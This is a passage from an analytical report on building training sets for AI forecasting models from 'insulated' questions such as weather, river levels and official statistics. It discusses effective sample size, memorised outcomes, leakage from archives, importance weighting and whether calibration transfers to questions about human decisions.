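| Births in a past month | Weeks to months | Near-complete count from birth certificates, with little political or financial interest in the result |
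| Unadjusted consumer price index | About two weeks | Prices already set and the figure normally final, but it comes from a sample and attracts political attention |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | Five days | Count of actual applications, though BLS's parent department revises it a week later |
| Payroll employment, first figure | About three weeks | Employers report from records, but late replies bring large revisions and the figure has already cost a commissioner her job |
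| Job openings | About a month | Employers have some latitude over what counts as an opening, and many do not reply |
| Consumer sentiment | None for the preliminary figure | People report their own expectations, which forecasts can change directly |

Births and prices would rank roughly the same in exposure to a forecast's influence if the question were asked a month earlier, because few births and only some prices can respond within a month. Job openings would become more exposed, since a firm that reads a forecast of recession can freeze hiring the same day.

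Consumer sentiment is the least insulated of these statistics, even though the University of Michigan compiles it by a fixed method. The survey asks people how they expect the economy and their own finances to develop, so a widely read forecast of recession can change their answers. The university also publishes a preliminary figure before it finishes the month's interviews. AP's *Jobs and how consumers and businesses feel about the economy* (2026) lists December's preliminary figure for the 4th of that month. A question about the final December figure would still be open to influence after that date, including from the preliminary figure, which later respondents may have seen in the news.

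## How many independent questions could such a training set contain?

Developers have trained AI forecasters on sets of questions of very different sizes. Afifi and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 questions from Polymarket, and Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, used about 10,000 generated by a language model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) assembled a public set of 52,183, called OpenForesight. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues) used about 110,000. Of these, 10,000 came from Polymarket, and a language model wrote the rest from dated material such as news articles.

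These sets contain some insulated questions, but nobody selected for them. One example from Turtel and colleagues' test set asks about a two-degree bracket for London's high temperature. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 74% of the questions are about politics and finance, and the rest cover weather, technology and other subjects. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers from OpenForesight, which cut the set from 150,500 to 62,279 at that step. This selected against insulated questions, since most of them are about numbers.

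### A daily supply of new questions

*FutureWorld*, the live training system from the first section, automatically collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses fixed rules and templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as the one about the Dallas temperature bracket of 84–85°F. A language model then rejects questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish, or impossible to settle from public evidence. Over seven days of observation, the system averaged about 2,047 candidates a day.

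The system keeps 500 of the candidate questions. It uses keywords to sort the candidates into domains such as sport or finance, then divides the 500 places among the domains as equally as the supply of questions allows. Within each domain, it groups questions with similar meanings, making as many groups as there are places, and picks one question from each group.

The model makes its forecasts at 8 p.m., and the system looks for the answers at 8:30 p.m. the next day. Over five days, it could not retrieve an answer for 36% of the questions on average, because a website updated late or the event was postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions, which leaves about 322 a day, so the eight days of training in the paper would have yielded roughly 2,600. At that rate, it would take over five months to collect as many questions as OpenForesight has, and most of a year to reach 110,000.

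Insulated questions should lose fewer answers, since weather stations and river gauges report on a schedule. But the grouping step would work less well on them, because questions with similar wording can have unrelated answers. Questions about the high temperature in Dallas and in Sydney are worded almost identically, though the two cities' weather on a given day is almost unrelated. The same storm can determine the answers to questions about rain in Dallas and the level of a nearby river, even though those questions are worded less alike.

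### The raw supply

Public records could supply far more insulated questions than *FutureWorld* finds. NOAA archives daily readings from tens of thousands of weather stations, and the USGS runs more than 10,000 stream gauges. The table uses only a fraction of these. Its 700 river gauges are the ones in basins with little human influence. The Kp index of magnetic disturbance has eight values a day. The other quantities are deliberately low assumptions.

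| Subject | Supply | Questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5,000 stations, each with a daily high, low and rainfall | 5,475,000 |
| Rivers | 700 gauges, daily level | 255,500 |
| Earthquakes | 200 regions, one question a week | 10,400 |
| Geomagnetic activity | 8 Kp values a day | 2,920 |
| Official statistics | 1,000 monthly series | 12,000 |
| Total | | 5,755,820 |

The raw number of questions is not a constraint. One question per reading gives nearly 16,000 questions a day, enough to match the largest of the four training sets in a week. A developer could multiply that total by ten or more by asking whether the Dallas high will exceed 80°F, 81°F, 82°F and so on.

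### Why the count misleads

If hot air covers northern Texas on 18 April, the highs in Dallas, Fort Worth and Waco will probably all be above normal. A model would learn little more from three questions about these highs than from one. Asking about ten temperature thresholds in Dallas adds even less, since a single thermometer reading determines all ten answers.

Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose that n questions come in groups of m, that any two answers in the same group have correlation ρ, and that different groups are independent. Then

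n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each answer has variance σ², the average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. If each pair of answers has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, the same as for a smaller number of independent answers.

If 1,000 stations each supply one question on the same day, and the correlation between any two answers is 0.1, the effective number of independent answers is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10. Adding stations barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. If different days were independent, a year's 365,000 questions would carry as much information as about 3,600 independent ones.

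Different days are not independent, because warm and cold spells last for days. Suppose the average across stations has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous day's average, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day. This multiplies the effective number of independent questions by (1 − 0.7)/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.18, and cuts it from 3,600 to about 640. Both correlations are illustrative, but with values like these, a third of a million questions could carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

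### How many independent regions the atmosphere has

Kunz and Laepple, in *Frequency-Dependent Estimation of Effective Spatial Degrees of Freedom*, estimate how many independent regions would vary in temperature as the globe does. They divide the average variance of temperature at single places by the variance of the global average, which gives the same answer as the formula above when all places have equal variance. In 7,000 years of simulated climate, for temperature swings lasting around five years, the globe behaved like about 25 independent regions if every place counted equally, and about 53 if places with more variable temperatures counted for more.

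An effective number of 25 corresponds to an average correlation of 1/25, or 0.04, between two places on Earth, so the illustrative 0.1 is probably too high for stations spread over the whole globe, though it may be too low for stations in one country. The simulated climate had fewer independent regions on longer timescales, with 10 or 16 for swings of about 70 years and 4 or 6 for swings of about 1,000 years. If this pattern extends to shorter timescales, daily temperatures should have more independent regions than the 25 to 53 found for five-year timescales, but we can't tell from those figures how many more.

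Real weather maps give numbers of the same order. *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999) examined 48 winters of data on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly half its value at sea level. This height reflects the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Five-day averages at 672 points across most of the Northern Hemisphere contained the equivalent of only about 19 to 24 independently varying patterns, depending on the measure. Spacing the points as much as 1,500 km apart hardly changed the result.

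Rainfall is usually more local than air pressure, but a dense network of gauges still adds little. For daily winter precipitation at 113 gauges in Switzerland, Bretherton and colleagues found an effective number of about 2.4. Three patterns accounted for 80% of the variation. (Their other measure gave 0.24, which they say cannot literally be a number of independent patterns. It comes out so low because rainfall has many small values and a few very large ones.)

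Yes-or-no answers are less correlated than the temperatures they are based on. If two normally distributed temperatures have a correlation of 0.1, and each question asks whether the temperature will exceed its own median, the answers have a correlation of about 0.064. One day's answers from 1,000 stations would then be equivalent to about 15 independent answers, instead of the 10 implied by a correlation of 0.1.

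### The effective number depends on the purpose

The formula for n_eff applies to estimating an average, such as the share of questions with the answer yes. Other purposes give other numbers, even with the same data. For testing whether forecasts correlate with outcomes, Bretherton and colleagues recommend a measure based on squared correlations. With the same correlation ρ between all m stations, it becomes

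m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²).

Since 0.1² is 0.01, the 1,000 stations are now equivalent to 91 independent ones. The correction for persistence also changes, from (1 − r)/(1 + r) to (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r is the correlation between one day and the next. The table compares the two purposes using the same illustrative correlations of 0.1 and 0.7.

| Purpose | One day | One year, if days were independent | One year, with persistence |
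|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating an average | 10 | 3,600 | 640 |
| Testing whether forecasts correlate with outcomes | 91 | 33,000 | 11,400 |

Rewording the questions can also make the first formula useless. Suppose half the questions ask whether the high will be above a threshold and the other half ask whether it will be below. On a hot day, the two halves tend to get opposite answers, so the average correlation between answers is close to zero. The formula would then count all 1,000 questions as independent, although the thermometers provide no more information than before.

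### Correlated outcomes and correlated errors

Training is a third purpose, and what matters for it is how strongly the forecast errors correlate once the forecaster has used the available information. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, −(r − y)², and p is the best probability that the evidence supports. A small increase in the forecast r changes the reward at a rate of

2(y − r) = 2(p − r) + 2(y − p).

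The term 2(p − r) is what the model should learn, because it points from the current forecast towards the right one. The term 2(y − p) is noise, which averages out over many questions. How quickly it averages out depends on the correlation between values of y − p at different stations, not on the correlation between the outcomes y.

The correlation between outcomes can differ greatly from the correlation between errors. In a heat wave, highs across Texas are well above normal together, so the outcomes are strongly correlated. But if the weather models predicted the heat wave, p already reflects it, and part of the remaining error comes from local causes, such as a patch of cloud over one airport. The errors will still be somewhat correlated. For example, if a cold front arrives six hours late, every station in its path will be warmer than predicted.

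Persistence matters much less for errors than for outcomes. With questions about the next day, the forecaster learns today's error before making tomorrow's forecast. If errors on successive days tended to be in the same direction, a good forecaster would correct for this, and the tendency would disappear. A model that has not yet learned the correction will repeat its error, but the correction is part of what training should teach it.

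Questions with longer lead times are less independent when the periods they cover overlap. If a developer asks every day about the total rainfall over the next 30 days, two questions written a day apart share 29 days of rain. A year contains only about twelve non-overlapping 30-day periods, however many questions the developer writes.

The number of independent questions depends heavily on the remaining correlation between stations. Suppose the questions are about the next day and the errors on different days are independent. If the errors at two stations have an average correlation of 0.1, a year of questions about 1,000 stations is equivalent to about 3,600 independent questions. At 0.01, it is equivalent to about 33,000, and at 0.001, about 183,000. These correlations are again illustrative. A developer could measure the real one with little effort by comparing archived probability forecasts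 with the outcomes and averaging the correlations between pairs of stations' errors.

Adding subjects can help more than adding stations. Earthquakes in Chile have practically no connection with rain in Dallas. Earthquakes in different regions are also nearly independent, so the 10,400 earthquake questions in the table could count as almost that many independent questions. But outside aftershock sequences, most of them would teach a model little beyond the base rate.

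Forecasters can estimate many official statistics from partial data, but a jump in oil prices affects hundreds of series in the same month, so the questions are not independent. If the errors in 1,000 monthly series had a correlation of 0.1, the year's 12,000 questions would provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. The Kp index has only one value at a time for the whole planet, and one magnetic storm can dominate its values for a day or more.

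A year of insulated questions could thus plausibly be equivalent to several thousand to several tens of thousands of independent ones, mostly about weather. Most existing training sets contain a similar number of questions, but those questions are correlated too, so this comparison somewhat understates the relative size of the insulated set. For example, one fall in the price of Bitcoin can settle dozens of contracts on Polymarket. Chandak and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only one question per news article, which removed nearly half of their remaining valid questions.

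### Outcomes the model already knows

The answer to any question about a date before a language model's knowledge cutoff may already be in its training data, and training on that question would then reward recall instead of forecasting. This limits the use of weather archives, which go back many decades and could otherwise multiply a year's supply of questions by forty or more.

Developers therefore use recent events. Mantic's questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, after its model's cutoff. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used forecast dates from only seven months, July 2024 to January 2025. The cutoff isn't always known. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3, whose developers published no official cutoff. When asked, the model most often gave October 2023 or June 2024. OpenForesight includes questions that resolved from January 2024 onwards, so the model's original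 training data may already have included some of the answers. Chandak and colleagues tested the model only on events from May 2025 onwards, after its release.

The risk of memorisation probably varies widely between insulated questions. Thousands of web pages repeat the headline inflation rate or the magnitude of a disastrous earthquake, whereas the high temperature at a small airport on an ordinary day in 2011 may appear only in a data file. But a model could still remember that Texas had an exceptionally hot summer that year and raise its probabilities of high temperatures at every station in the state.

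A developer could test whether a model remembers past weather by giving it the same kinds of evidence for questions from before and after its cutoff. A clearly better score on the earlier questions would suggest that it does, if the weather in the two periods was about equally predictable. If the model did no better on the earlier questions for obscure stations, decades of those stations' records might become usable. That would increase the effective sample size far more than adding stations, because each additional day brings new weather.

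Without older records, the supply of questions depends on how much time has passed since the model's cutoff. A developer who trains a model three months after its cutoff has only about 90 days of weather. That gives about 900 effective observations at 10 a day, or about 8,200 at 91 a day. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed training set also loses value with each new generation of models, because the new models may have read about the events in it.

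Training can reveal outcomes. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect began to learn what happened after the forecast dates. Correlated questions can cause a milder version of the same problem. Once an update has rewarded high forecasts for Dallas on 18 April, a question about Fort Worth on that date is not entirely new. Putting all the questions about one day into the same update reduces the problem.

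The test questions also need to be independent of the training questions. If a developer assigned stations and dates at random to the training and test sets, the training set might include Dallas on 18 April and the test set Fort Worth on the same day. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

### Answers in the archive

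A model that can search the web may look up the outcome of a past event. This is especially easy for insulated questions, because their resolution source is often a public table with one row per day. The model only has to open the station's page and read the row for 18 April.

Limiting a search engine to earlier dates does not reliably keep out later information. Chandak and colleagues note that publishers update articles after the stated publication date, and that later events can affect how a search engine ranks its results. They instead used fixed monthly snapshots of news, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before a question resolved. That gap is too long for most weather questions, since detailed forecasts have little value beyond about two weeks.

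Afifi and colleagues let their model search, but passed everything it found through three filters. One blocks prediction-market sites and their copies. Another checks publication dates and deletes individual lines that contain later facts. A separate language model then judges whether each remaining result reveals the outcome. The forecasting model could also request financial data that stopped at the forecast date and Wikipedia pages as they stood then.

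Cutting off the data at the forecast date suits insulated questions best, because each reading has its own timestamp. A developer could give the model the station's readings up to the previous day and the weather forecast as issued that morning, and turn off web search. The data must still match what was available at the time. A list of records showing that Dallas set its record high for 18 April in 2026 gives away the answer to a question about that day. A long-term average that includes the day also leaks a little information, as does a weather analysis corrected using later observations.

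Asking about the future, as *FutureWorld* does, avoids both memorised outcomes and leaks from archives, because tomorrow's high temperature hasn't been recorded yet. But the training set can then grow only as each day's weather is observed. Even a thousand stations would take about a year to collect 3,600 effective observations, at a combined 10 a day.

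## What would such a training set leave out?

People who want a forecast usually ask who will win an election, whether a ceasefire will hold, whether a company will close a factory, or when a rival will release a new product, and seldom ask what a river gauge will read. A training set of insulated questions would leave out almost all of these common questions, because the people who decide the outcomes can read forecasts and act on them.

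Spending on Polymarket gives a rough measure of the mismatch. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed purchases worth $23.67 billion between November 2022 and March 2026. Sport attracted 36.8% of the money, politics 28.5% and cryptocurrency 25.2%. Weather attracted only 0.7%, although it made up 95% of the raw supply of insulated questions estimated in the previous section. The spending figures show what people like to bet on, and a ministry or a company would presumably care less about football and more about policy.

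### What questions about people demand

Mantic describes its field as "judgmental forecasting", meaning prediction that requires human-like research and reasoning, in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines. It applies to subjects such as geopolitics, technology, business and economic policy, where there is often too little data for a statistical model. A typical question is "Will [event] occur before [date]?"

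One of Mantic's examples is whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026. Its research agents look for reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and news about the Venezuelan economy. But a government can move ships either to attack or to win concessions without attacking. Suppose a government intends to attack in 10% of such standoffs, and moves its forces in 90% of those. If it also moves them as a bluff in 30% of the other standoffs, a build-up raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 25%. If it bluffs in only 5% of them, the same build-up raises the probability to 67%. The forecaster has to judge how often this government bluffs, usually from a handful of past cases. Weather questions don't require this judgment, because nobody controls the weather to mislead forecasters.

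Announced plans also slip. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 150 questions, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets per question. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65, but no such tariff took effect in time. Karkar and Chopra call this error rumour overweighting. They chose the example to illustrate the error, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

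Mantic's method accounts for deadlines explicitly. The model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight and a distribution of dates on which the event might next happen, and calculates the probability that it happens before the deadline. Suppose there is a 40% chance that talks are going well, in which case an agreement takes four months on average, and a 60% chance that they have stalled, in which case it takes five years on average. If the rate at which agreements occur is constant within each scenario, the probability of one within three months is 0.4(1 − exp(−3/4)) + 0.6(1 − exp(−3/60)), or 24%. Within six months it is 37%.

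Most such events don't happen on time. In a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the first quarter of 2025, 18.8% of the questions of this type resolved yes. A question writer can choose thresholds that give weather questions the same yes rate. A model trained on those questions would learn to give low probabilities, but it would not learn which announcements to believe.

Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on its roughly 10,000 questions and tested it on the next quarter's tournament. Mantic reports Metaculus's baseline score, 100(1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Always saying 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. The geometric mean of q rose from about 65% to about 69%. Always saying 18.8% would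 have scored 22.3, so the model was using evidence about individual cases both before and after training. When Mantic trained the model without the research summaries and the tools for describing scenarios, its score rose by only 3 points instead of 7.

This result shows that training on judgmental questions improves forecasts of other judgmental questions. Mantic did not train a model on weather for comparison.

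### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

Machine learning has a standard remedy for a training set with the wrong mix of cases. Let x describe a question, including its subject and the evidence. Let p_train(x) be how often such questions occur in training, and p_target(x) how often users ask them. Importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000, multiplies the score on each training question by

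w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x).

The table applies this to two invented training sets. The first has a few questions about decisions by governments and companies, and the second has none.

| Category | Share of users' questions | Share of mixed set | Weight | Share of insulated set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.25 |
| Official statistics | 30% | 15% | 2 | 20% | 1.5 |
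| Decisions | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0% | Undefined |

Suppose a model's Brier scores are 0.10 on weather, 0.18 on statistics and 0.24 on decisions. Its average on the questions users ask is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.194. Its unweighted average on the mixed set is 0.119, which is misleadingly good, but its weighted average is also 0.194. Training on the weighted score therefore optimizes the model for the questions users ask.

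With the insulated set, the weight for decisions would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. Only the other two categories contribute to the weighted score, adding 0.02 and 0.054 for a total of 0.074. If the model's Brier score on decisions were 0.60 instead of 0.24, its users would get an average score of 0.374, but the weighted training score would still be 0.074, so training would not favour the better model. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove more generally that when the target includes cases that never occur in training, the weighted error is too low for every possible model.

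Even when reweighting works, it reduces the effective sample size. When weights average 1, that size is roughly the number of questions divided by the average squared weight, which is 5.65 for the mixed set. Ten thousand questions would then provide about as much information as 1,770 equally weighted ones, before any loss from correlation between the answers. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses the resulting instability and a common compromise, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weight of 10 becomes 3.2. This makes the estimate steadier but only partly corrects the mix, and it does nothing for a category with no questions.

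The method also assumes that the same evidence implies the same probability in both sets, which isn't always true. In Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025, a contract priced at 75 cents had an estimated 69.1% probability of resolving yes if it was about weather, and 88.6% if it was about politics (Le, 2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). A model that learned from weather markets to forecast slightly below such prices would adjust political prices in the wrong direction.

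A developer can't solve this problem by describing the questions differently. If x includes only the price, then weather and politics questions overlap, but the same price means different things in the two subjects. If x also includes the subject, the price has a consistent meaning within each subject, but the subjects no longer overlap and the weight is undefined.

A model may still do well on cases absent from its training data. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with coloured points in a two-by-two grid of squares. They trained a classifier to predict the colours using points almost entirely from the two squares on the left, then tested it on all four. Importance weighting worked well for one arrangement of colours and failed completely for another. Their own method succeeded for both by also training directly on the few available points from the two squares on the right. For forecasting,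 the equivalent would be to add some questions about human decisions.

### Do models already forecast the weather well?

Scores by subject might indicate how much the missing questions differ from the insulated ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models received only the text of each question, with no news and no search. About half of the questions resolved after 30 June 2025, and Li and colleagues treat these as coming after the models' knowledge cutoffs. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a cutoff of January 2026, so it may have read about some of the outcomes.)

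On these later questions, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.123 to 0.166 on weather and 0.195 to 0.208 on sport. Each model scored at least 0.039 lower on weather than on sport, whereas the largest average difference between any two Claude versions that the paper compares was 0.009. These results could give the impression that language models are good at forecasting the weather.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Brier scores are not comparable between sets with different base rates, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A constant forecast at the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which changes with b. Li and colleagues compare every category with the same constant forecast, which scored 0.216 on the later questions as a whole, implying that about 32% of them resolved yes. They don't give the yes rate for weather alone.

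The yes rate was probably much lower. Polymarket splits a day's high temperature into ranges and asks a separate yes-or-no question about each. Only one range can contain the day's high. The ranges in a listing copied on Orrery's *Highest temperature in NYC on May 6?* include 56–57°F, 58–59°F and 60–61°F. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count 19,962 weather questions in 2,576 such groups. If exactly one question in each group resolved yes, the yes rate was 13%. The table shows what a constant forecast would score at different yes rates.

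| Yes rate | Where the rate comes from | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | One winning range per Polymarket group | 0.112 |
| 15% | Illustration | 0.128 |
| 24% | Kalshi weather contracts, from Le | 0.182 |
| 32% | All later questions in Li and colleagues' sample | 0.216 |

If 13% of the weather questions resolved yes, all four Claude models did worse than a constant forecast. At 15%, the best model beat the constant by less than 0.005. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, since with only 115 weather questions the standard error of the constant's score would be about 0.023. At 24%, all four models would have shown real skill. Li and colleagues could settle this by publishing the yes rate for each category.

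The comparison with sport might even reverse. Le found that 35.3% of Polymarket's sports questions resolved yes. If the same were true here, forecasting 35.3% on every question would score 0.228, and the Claude models would have beaten that by 0.020 to 0.033. They may have added little on weather, since they had no numerical forecast to work from.

Other studies rank the subjects differently. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), 12 models answered Metaculus questions with the help of recent news summaries. Eight of the models did worst on environment and energy, the category that includes weather, and nearly all the models did better on politics than on economics. The smaller categories have few questions, and differences in yes rates could distort these scores too. Even within Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on 34 geopolitical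 questions, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same ones. We can't yet tell from scores like these which subjects are easy for language models.

### Existing training sets are skewed too

No ideal sample of what users want to know exists, so it would be unfair to compare an insulated set with one. Paleka and colleagues describe how each platform reflects its users' interests. Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency and sport, and Manifold, where anyone can create a question, has many personal ones, such as whether the question's creator will go to the gym today. Datasets that combine platforms also reflect these interests. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) collected questions from five platforms, and over 80% of those since June 2023 came from Manifold and Polymarket.

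Questions from other sources have their own bias. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, had 6,402 questions in the version that Paleka and colleagues examined. Half came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates about whether the number of events in a region would increase. Only 98 were about the environment or energy. Paleka and colleagues also examined a dataset that a language model had generated from daily news. By what they admit is a subjective estimate, over 90% of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

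Favouring questions that resolve quickly can skew a training set towards weather. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six AI models traded on Kalshi, and most of the contracts that settled were about weather, because Kalshi opens new temperature and rainfall contracts every day.

But developers can correct most of this skew, because the questions they need exist. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 357,359 Polymarket questions about sport, 243,242 about cryptocurrency and 46,883 about politics. A developer who wants equal numbers can take 40,000 of each. Some gaps would remain. A model can't learn about the next decade from questions that resolve within a few months, and few platforms have questions about a company's internal decisions. An insulated set also leaves out nearly everything that depends on the choice of one person or group.

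### Widening the set towards human affairs

Counts over large populations are the easiest addition. Americans hold about two million weddings a year, or roughly 170,000 a month. If a forecast of next month's total led one couple in 10,000 to change their date, all in the same direction, the total would move by 17. If a good forecaster's uncertainty is normal with a standard deviation of 3,000, then by the bound used earlier for the weather, the probability of passing any threshold changes by at most 0.4 × 17/3,000, or about 0.002. Similar questions could cover hospital admissions, patent applications or trips on a city's underground.

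A forecast can influence even a total over a large population if people have a reason to react in the same way. Millions of drivers buy petrol, but a forecast of a shortage can send many of them to the pumps on the same day. An election also adds up millions of choices, but a forecast can affect turnout and donations, and a few thousand votes may decide the race. A forecast is least likely to influence counts where people neither care about the total nor gain by anticipating it. Questions about these counts teach a model about habits, seasons and trends, but less about the individual choices that users ask about, because those largely average out in the total.

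Questions about events that have happened but that nobody has reported yet come closer to what users want. These events can include decisions, and the forecast comes too late to change them, just as it comes too late to change official statistics once the reference period has closed.

| Question | When people make the choice | What could still change the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did a large investment fund increase its stake in a company last quarter? | By the last day of the quarter, up to 45 days before the fund has to report | Very little, since the fund has to report its actual holdings |
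| Who won an election, after the polls have closed? | By the close of voting | Disputes over individual ballots, which matter only in a close race |
| Which side did a supreme court take, after its private vote? | Often months before the ruling | Judges can change sides while drafting |
| Did a company's quarterly profit exceed a given amount? | Mostly by the end of the quarter | Managers choose accounting estimates with analysts' forecasts in view |

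Company profits are the weakest of these examples because forecasts directly affect the profits that companies report. Many more companies narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than narrowly miss them, which suggests that managers adjust the figures to meet the forecasts. Forecasts are much less able to affect the outcome of the fund question, and answering it requires a model to work out what a particular group of investors wanted and knew. Insiders already know the answers to most of these questions, so a developer would also have to guard against leaks.

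The delay between a decision and its publication exists mainly in institutions with formal procedures, such as courts, regulators and investment funds. Journalists report the start of a war, a resignation or a factory closure within hours, which leaves hardly any time to ask questions about it. From questions about finished decisions, a model can learn to infer what a court has decided, but not to predict whether something will happen by a deadline, such as whether two governments that are still negotiating will reach an agreement by June.

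A developer could instead train a model on ordinary political questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff, as Mantic did. Forecasts made during training cannot change those outcomes either, but forecasts published before the deadline, including market prices, could have influenced them. The model can therefore learn from cases in which a forecast helped to bring about its own outcome.

The remaining option is to accept some questions that are not insulated, as in the mixed set above. Insulated questions made up 95% of that set but carry only half of the total weight in training, because the other 5%, which are about decisions, get a weight of 10 to correct the mix.

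## Does training on these questions teach forecasting that works elsewhere?

A model trained only on insulated questions would never practise forecasting what a government or a company will do. It might still get better at this if some of what it learns from weather and statistics applies to other subjects. The evidence on such transfer is indirect, because Mantic, Turtel and colleagues, and others who have trained AI forecasters used questions about human affairs or mixtures of subjects. The gains across domains in *FutureWorld* also followed training on all the domains together.

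### Four parts of forecasting

How much transfers probably depends on the part of forecasting. The table lists four parts and how well insulated questions exercise each.

| Part | Practice on insulated questions | What human affairs add |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Plenty, since every forecast gets a score | Possibly different errors on each subject |
| Use of base rates | Plenty, since long records supply the rates | Deciding which past cases are comparable |
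| Finding and weighing evidence | Some, mostly measurements and numerical forecasts | Conflicting reports, some from people with a reason to mislead |
| Causal understanding | Little, since numerical models do most of the work | Motives, rules and reactions, including reactions to forecasts |

Calibration transfers if a model makes the same error on every subject. Suppose events it gives a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time. If this is true of both weather and politics, learning to say 75% instead on weather questions will also correct its political forecasts. But if the model is overconfident about weather and underconfident about politics, the same adjustment will make its political forecasts worse. Errors can differ by subject in this way, as they did on Kalshi, where a price of 75 cents was too high for weather contracts and too low for political ones.

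Insulated questions can teach a model to start from a base rate, but they seldom require the harder step of choosing one. Weather records show how often the high in Dallas on 18 April has exceeded 80°F. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a government will lose a confidence vote first has to decide which past votes count. Suppose that governments have lost 5% of all such votes, but 30% of those they faced without a majority. Neither figure clearly suits a minority government whose opponents are divided.

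Causal understanding matters most when someone asks what would follow from a decision. Conditional questions are similar, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. They are not quite causal, because a recession could cause both the election result and the crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Those models are now old, but the result shows that skill on one type of question does not always carry over to another, even when the subject is the same.

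### Calibration on new subjects and in new formats

The best evidence that calibration can transfer comes from OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model that Chandak and colleagues trained on OpenForesight, their set of about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Most of the answers are names or places. A typical question is "Who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025?" The model gives its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² plus a bonus of 1 if the guess is right, and −q² if it is wrong. Apart from the bonus, this is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

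The bonus encourages the model to guess on hard questions. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right and the model honestly reports q = 0.05, its expected Brier reward is 0.0025, so it gains almost nothing by looking for a good guess. The bonus adds 0.05, twenty times as much. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time without the bonus and about 4% of the time with it. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its probability honestly.

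Training also improved the model's calibration on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The model answered these without any retrieved articles, so it could not have improved by reading the news more carefully. It had apparently learned something general about how often its own answers are right.

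A separate experiment found that transfer can be limited. Chandak and colleagues trained the same base model separately on three sets of 20,000 questions. The yes-or-no questions came from the platform Manifold, and the free-form ones from Forbes articles. They tested each resulting model on free-form questions from the Guardian and yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

| Training set | Free-form score (higher is better) | Better on Metaculus? |
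|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | – |
| 20,000 yes-or-no questions | 0.004 | Yes |
| 20,000 free-form questions | 0.086 | No |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Yes |

A plausible explanation is that the two formats require different kinds of estimate. In a free-form question, the model estimates the probability that its own best guess is right. In a yes-or-no question, it estimates the probability of an event that someone else has described, which may be only 3%. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the Manifold and Forbes questions also cover different subjects. The Manifold questions also go back five years, so many of the answers may have been in the model's training data.

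OpenForecaster's consistency changed unevenly too. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and on one measure the model's violations of this rule grew by 46%. Across ten such checks, violations fell by 15% on that measure and by 4% on another, according to the appendix. (The main text gives larger improvements, of 44% and 19%.)

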